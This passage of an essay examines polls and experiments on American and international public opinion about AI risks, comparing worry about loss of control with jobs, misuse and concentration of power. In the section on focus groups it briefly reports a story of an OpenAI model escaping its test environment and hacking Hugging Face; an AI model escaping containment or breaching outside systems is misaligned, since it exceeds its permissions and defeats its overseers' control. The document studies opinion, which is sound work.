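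September's news may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, and The Argument asked whether extinction is *likely*. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would probably be concerned that AI could threaten survival, might be unsure how to answer YouGov's question, and would not call extinction likely.

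Headlines can distort the answers further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published the same day, apparently describes the same poll, but people can see a moderate risk without fearing it.

Asking people how concerned they are also encourages them to say they are concerned. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked this about AI in general in March, 80 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to select from a list all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and only 47 percent selected "concerned". In Quinnipiac's polls, 38 percent were "very concerned" about AI in March, and the same share were "very concerned"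 about human survival in September. That could be a coincidence, or many people may express the same general unease whichever question they hear.

Some people may have no settled opinion. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore often lets people answer "not sure", and on some questions about a fifth of them do. Only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival, so some of the "somewhat concerned" may have been unsure.

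How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. It leaves out polls that use online panels anyone can join. Roser warns that in one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, so its figures are more useful for following a trend than for establishing exactly how many people hold a view.

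### Jobs, surveillance and powerful companies

Loss of control has to compete for people's worry with much more familiar dangers. Several pollsters asked about more than one of them in the same survey:

| Poll | Loss of control or human survival | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2026 | 41% concerned that a technology will end the human race | 84% concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 76% about government surveillance |
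| Blue Rose Research, September 2026 | 64% think a threat to human survival likely | 80% expect extensive job losses |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% think the same about protecting workers |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents | 52% more concerned about humans using AI to do harm |

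Loss of control or a threat to human survival ranks below the other risks, or at most level with them. But this doesn't show that people think it matters less, since someone nearly certain of job losses could still consider a small chance of extinction the greater danger.

The figures from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, need extra caution because critics had already faulted its earlier AI polling. Other polls give some support to its figure for jobs. In March, 70 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Gallup (2026) found in May that Americans, especially young adults, had become more sceptical about AI's effect on work.

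The finding that 64 percent thought a threat to survival likely is harder to accept. In The Argument's poll three months earlier, only 27 percent thought extinction likely. A threat to survival need not end in extinction, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the difference can't safely be attributed to September's warnings.

Many Americans also suspect AI companies of wanting power. In a poll of 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to do by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-eight percent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, the same share said they were trying to replace human workers, and 71 percent said they were trying to advance science and medicine.

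This makes it hard to argue that the public has overlooked concentration of power in its ordinary form. The public may still have overlooked the extreme form, because CBS asked about the companies' motives and not about how much power they might gain. People might say that almost any large company wants more power without imagining that it could use AI to make itself or a government impossible to remove.

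### What people raise without a prompt

Expecting AI to wipe out humanity does not seem to have made voters much more likely to treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought so and did not list AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2 percent of voters who thought extinction likely and did list AI. They are roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, though rounding makes this figure very approximate. Among all voters, 6 percent listed AI.

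Some voters may have ranked the cost of living higher because they expected extinction only in the distant future, or doubted that any politician could prevent it. Others may simply have agreed with a frightening possibility they hadn't thought about before being asked. The poll can't distinguish between these voters, and it took place before the summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

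In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center asked Americans to explain in their own words why AI made them more concerned or more excited, without giving them a list of risks to agree with. Pew's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that concerned respondents mentioned lost jobs most often, followed by surveillance and privacy. A small minority wrote that AI would become too powerful or outsmart people. Some Americans therefore raised loss of control unprompted even then, but it was not a leading concern. The answers are too old to show what people would write after September 2026.

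More recent evidence of this kind is only anecdotal. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota after a poll that month. His "No. 1 concern" was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could picture them running up and down the interstate all day and night, and few people can picture a misaligned superintelligence as easily.

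Quinnipiac's respondents were also fairly moderate about what to do. Nearly half thought American companies should slow down, and only 30 percent thought they should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Since 38 percent were very concerned about human survival, at least some of the most worried did not want even a conditional halt.

The public therefore seems to need less persuading that AI could be catastrophic than that the risk is urgent.

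### Whose control

The clearest apparent support for preventing loss of control comes from a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that large majorities of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, while about half said the same of promoting technological innovation.

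But "human control" is easy to support, and people can mean at least three things by it. Some may want to be sure a machine cannot escape its operators, which is the meaning that matters for AI takeover. Others may want elected governments to control AI because they think a few companies control it now. Still others may want more say over the AI they meet at work, in shops or on their phones. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey that asked about the third meaning, namely how much control people have over AI in their own lives.

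The distinction matters because 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If that figure and AP-NORC's are both right, more than half of American adults want humans to control AI but have little or no trust in those leaders.

Pew's open-ended answers confirm that some concerned people think AI will outsmart us, while others worry about what governments and technology companies will do with it. The critic of the New York canvasser had suspected that voters who agreed about "losing control" had the second worry in mind. A pollster could find out how many do by asking everyone who wants human control to describe, in their own words, what losing it would look like.

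### Other countries

Most of these polls are American, and worry about AI varies widely between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". The result is evidence against the idea that people fear AI only because they haven't used it, though wealthy countries also differ from poorer ones in their news and labour markets.

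According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans are among the more pessimistic about AI. Thirty-five percent said its present effect on society was negative and 10 percent said it was positive, while most called it mixed. In a 32-country survey published the same year, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

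None of these figures isolates loss of control, so they can't show whether people in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil worry about it less than Americans do. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world.

### After the September warnings

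The best way to tell whether Coxon's resignation changed opinion is to compare answers to the same pollster's question before and after 8 September. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, so this opinion barely changed even though the resignation was one of the largest AI stories ever. But people might become much more afraid of a future superintelligence without changing their minds about the chatbots they use now.

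Comparing results from different pollsters is less reliable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say this at 63 percent in February, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September. The two figures are nearly equal, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while hardly any of AP-NORC's gave no opinion. Among respondents with an opinion, the share falls from 75 percent to about 65. The September warnings are very unlikely to have made Americans more relaxed about the pace of AI, so the difference probably comes from the answer options the polls offered.

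YouGov did find rising worry about AI in September. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported it in Britain in the week of the warnings, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported it in the United States. In the American poll, taken on 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

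This division between the parties is fairly new. Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 concerns. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and a model based on demographics explained only 8 percent of the variation. But by about September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives had barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent.

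If warnings about AI had been equally persuasive to everyone, conservatives' worry should have risen too. Some liberals may have become more worried because a Republican president opposed slowing AI down, or because they disliked the people who owned the technology. Their worry would still be real, but it wouldn't mean they had accepted the argument that people could become unable to correct AI systems.

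The worry had not disappeared by October. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, five weeks after Coxon's post, and Park reports that more Americans than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Negative expectations about AI's effects on the environment and schools had also risen sharply, mostly because of young adults. On 30 October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

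Americans were still more negative about AI after the September headlines had passed, but the shift began before them. Gallup had already found attitudes cooling in May after two years of improvement, and the sharp rises that Pew found in October concerned schools and the environment, which Coxon had not warned about. It is still unknown whether fear of loss of control itself rose in September and then lasted. Quinnipiac could help answer that by asking people again to choose between humans and autonomous agents, in a month when rogue AI is not in the news.

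## Experiments on how people respond to different accounts of the risk

Polls can show that opinion about AI has changed, but seldom why. Experiments are better at this, because when randomly assigned groups read different texts, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the texts. Researchers have used experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. They have done less to test whether warnings about loss of control are less persuasive than warnings about misuse or concentration of power, although the practical case for talking about the other two first depends on this.

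### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction claim became prominent in 2023, the year of the one-sentence statement on extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an essay for the AI education group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that a future system might go rogue. But they expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to become capable of the same harm much earlier. They also warned that rules against future rogue AI could entrench the executives who were asking for them. They thought extreme risks belonged in the conversation but should not dominate it. Their complaint that loss of control was crowding out misuse and concentration of power is nearly the reverse of Nate Soares's.

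Kayser-Bril (2026), writing on behalf of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the stronger accusation that AI companies delay regulation by pointing to harms that have not happened. He compares them to tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research into harms that scientists had already found. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

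The sequence fits his theory, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and could have alarmed politicians without a corporate strategy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about investment in AI, which ChatGPT may have attracted before many people feared extinction. Even if talk of extinction does create hype, that doesn't show that hype makes anyone do less about present harms.

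Part of the claim is about how people think, and that part can be tested. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

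Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

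The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

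Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would still look statistically significant by chance, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests. After this adjustment, the only figures in the table that remain significant are the two from Study 1 and the 0.25 from Study 3, all of which are increases. The headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about what AI does now.

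The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly misses significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Based on its published p-value, that study appears compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not with one of 0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect on this measure is still possible, though it would be a weak reason to avoid discussing extinction.

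The experiments are less informative about institutions. Participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, so worrying more about extinction did not require them to worry less about anything else. But an editor has only one front page, and a legislator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on deepfakes. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which are the subject of Kayser-Bril's accusation.

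A group starting a campaign like ControlAI's, which has briefed 279 lawmakers in Britain, could run an experiment by randomly choosing whether each briefing covers extinction or only present harms. It could then count how many lawmakers given each version went on to raise deepfakes or discrimination in Parliament. If about 140 lawmakers received each version, and roughly half would raise such subjects anyway, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more.

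Hoes and Gilardi's design could also test whether headlines about immediate harms make people worry less about existential ones, which is a version of the distraction that Soares fears. Their paper concentrates on the opposite effect, but anyone could test for this one using the data they have published.

### Which risks people find persuasive

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the test that best supports advocates who begin with dangers other than loss of control. The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation.

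In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages selected at random and chose the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, and existential risk came last.

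Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this result partly to people avoiding reminders of death. They think a message like the title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gets attention and then triggers psychological defences. That may be true, but their test didn't measure why people chose one message over another. Because the test compared themes with each other, one had to come last, even if all six would persuade people who saw nothing else. Each theme also had only three messages, which is very few. A single sentence about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and one bad sentence about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. The paper's summary calls existential risk the worst theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

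Two other surveys put versions of the three risks side by side. In the Clearer Thinking survey that Travis M. describes, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed about 6,200 Americans on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. They asked respondents when AI companies should face major fines or penalties, and showed them anonymous quotations from public figures in random order.

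| Survey | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Existential risk came last of six themes | Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle | Inequality, the nearest theme, did badly |
| Travis M. | Ceding control to AI came 7th of 16, superintelligence 13th | Misinformation came 1st, scams 2nd, autonomous weapons 6th | Authoritarian control came 3rd, concentration of power 5th |
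| Toscano and Stone | 69% would penalise a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant | 70% would penalise a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist | 44% agreed with a quotation saying AI would install "a rich and powerful elite" |

Loss of control ranks below the other two in the Clearer Thinking ranking, but its position depends heavily on the wording. People worried more about gradually handing decisions to AI than about superintelligence, though both are forms of loss of control. The gap between 5th and 7th place is too small to be reliable. The longer description of superintelligence also made the comparison less clear, because it included the risk that one person in control of such a system might control the world, which is concentration of power.

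Toscano and Stone's figures for a rogue AI and a terrorist are almost identical. People who doubt that AI will ever go rogue can still want its makers to pay if it does, so these figures don't measure how likely people think such a disaster is. But many laws about loss of control need only public support for making them pay. The 44 percent who agreed with the quotation from Senator Josh Hawley were answering a different kind of question, so that figure is not comparable with the other two. None of the quotations was a warning about loss of control.

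None of these surveys randomly assigned people to read about one risk rather than another, but Clearer Thinking randomly varied how much detail people read. Half its participants got a sentence on each of 16 concerns, and the other half got longer descriptions with examples. Those who got the longer descriptions were more worried by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant, so detail alone seems to make little difference to how worried people are.

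### A real example

A real incident may persuade people more than warnings from the leaders of AI companies. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals gave continuous reactions to a script about AI risk. The July script quoted warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced many liberals but few conservatives, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The August script replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard the story, and many were horrified.

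Engagious concludes that the incident made catastrophic risks believable to people who had dismissed them as fearmongering. The script covered all three risks, so an example of AI escaping control may have helped make misuse and tyranny believable too. At least since July, an adviser who begins with bioweapons because loss of control sounds like science fiction may be presenting the risks in the wrong order.

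The evidence is only suggestive. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it does not report the number of participants or name its client. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, dropping the argument that AI makes people stupid and admitting that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. Still, the finding could plausibly explain why existential risk did so badly in October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to what feels concrete, and in 2025 advocates could describe dismissed workers and bereaved parents but had no comparable story about loss of control.

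In July, participants backed six policies for regulating AI, including an emergency "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who want only those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction, though those who want a halt to superintelligence probably do.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these tests randomly assigns people to read about loss of control, misuse or concentration of power and then compares the results. Large experiments on messages about AI have looked at other things. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults, in which every message was about what AI is or the bias within it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than a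 thousand videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example accuses "mega-corporations" of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. That message is close to concentration of power in its ordinary form, but the firm measured support for a party, not worry about a risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer in design, since it randomly assigns AI experts one of four readings. One is by Stuart Russell on alignment. Another, which serves as a neutral baseline, is a WIRED article about a way to block malicious use, so it is not the best case for worrying about misuse.

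A fair test would need four groups: three that each read about one of the risks, and a fourth that reads about something unrelated. The texts should match in length, severity and source, and either all or none should include a real incident. Researchers should write perhaps ten texts for each risk, so that the result doesn't depend on one weak sentence. To detect a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, and somewhat more to allow for differences between the texts. The total could stay within the 10,800 people that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

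The most important choice in these experiments is which outcome to measure. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who read about bioweapons sign a petition for stricter checks on laboratories, and that 20 of every 100 who read about loss of control sign a petition for limits on superintelligence. The first text is more persuasive, but someone who mainly fears loss of control should prefer the second, unless the first also increases support for limits on superintelligence. Researchers should therefore ask every group about every policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to rules broad enough to cover the risk of extinction, though they admit this is not guaranteed.

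### Describing AI as if it were human

Some critics suspect that people fear losing control of AI because journalists and companies describe AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which ran between January and May 2026 with American and South Korean government funding. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

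Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of them read, in a version that used human terms, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with statements, including one that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

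The combined evidence for both technologies suggested that human-like wording had no effect on concern about loss of control. The evidence for language models alone, the technology most relevant to the dispute, was inconclusive, so the wording might still have a small effect there. But if it were a major cause of the fear, several pages of it should have made a noticeable difference.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less faith in safety testing, but the result for loss of control was again inconclusive. This is weak evidence that such warnings fail to raise worry about loss of control, because Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers and asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading. If the second set was harder to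 agree with, the change could have hidden a real increase in worry. The comparison of human-like and plain wording avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

### From one reading to months of debate

All these experiments paid people to read something and measured their opinions soon afterwards. They can show that a text can change people's answers, and in which direction, but not how long the change lasts or what happens when people choose their own news, hear the other side and talk to their friends. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines with no reply, whereas readers in September 2026 saw Jacob Coxon's warning alongside Evan Hubinger's agreement, Gary Marcus's rebuttal and suspicions of marketing.

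Repetition makes it especially hard to estimate the effect of a long debate from the effect of one reading. Suppose people see existential headlines once a week, and each week's headlines raise their rating by 0.25 points on the five-point scale, as in Study 3. If half of the accumulated effect wears off every week, the total will never exceed 0.5 points. If none of it wears off, someone at the bottom of the scale will reach the top in 16 weeks. Both assumptions fit the experiment equally well, because it ended before any of the effect could wear off. Researchers could narrow the range by sending some of the same people new articles every week and others none, then questioning them all again after a month.
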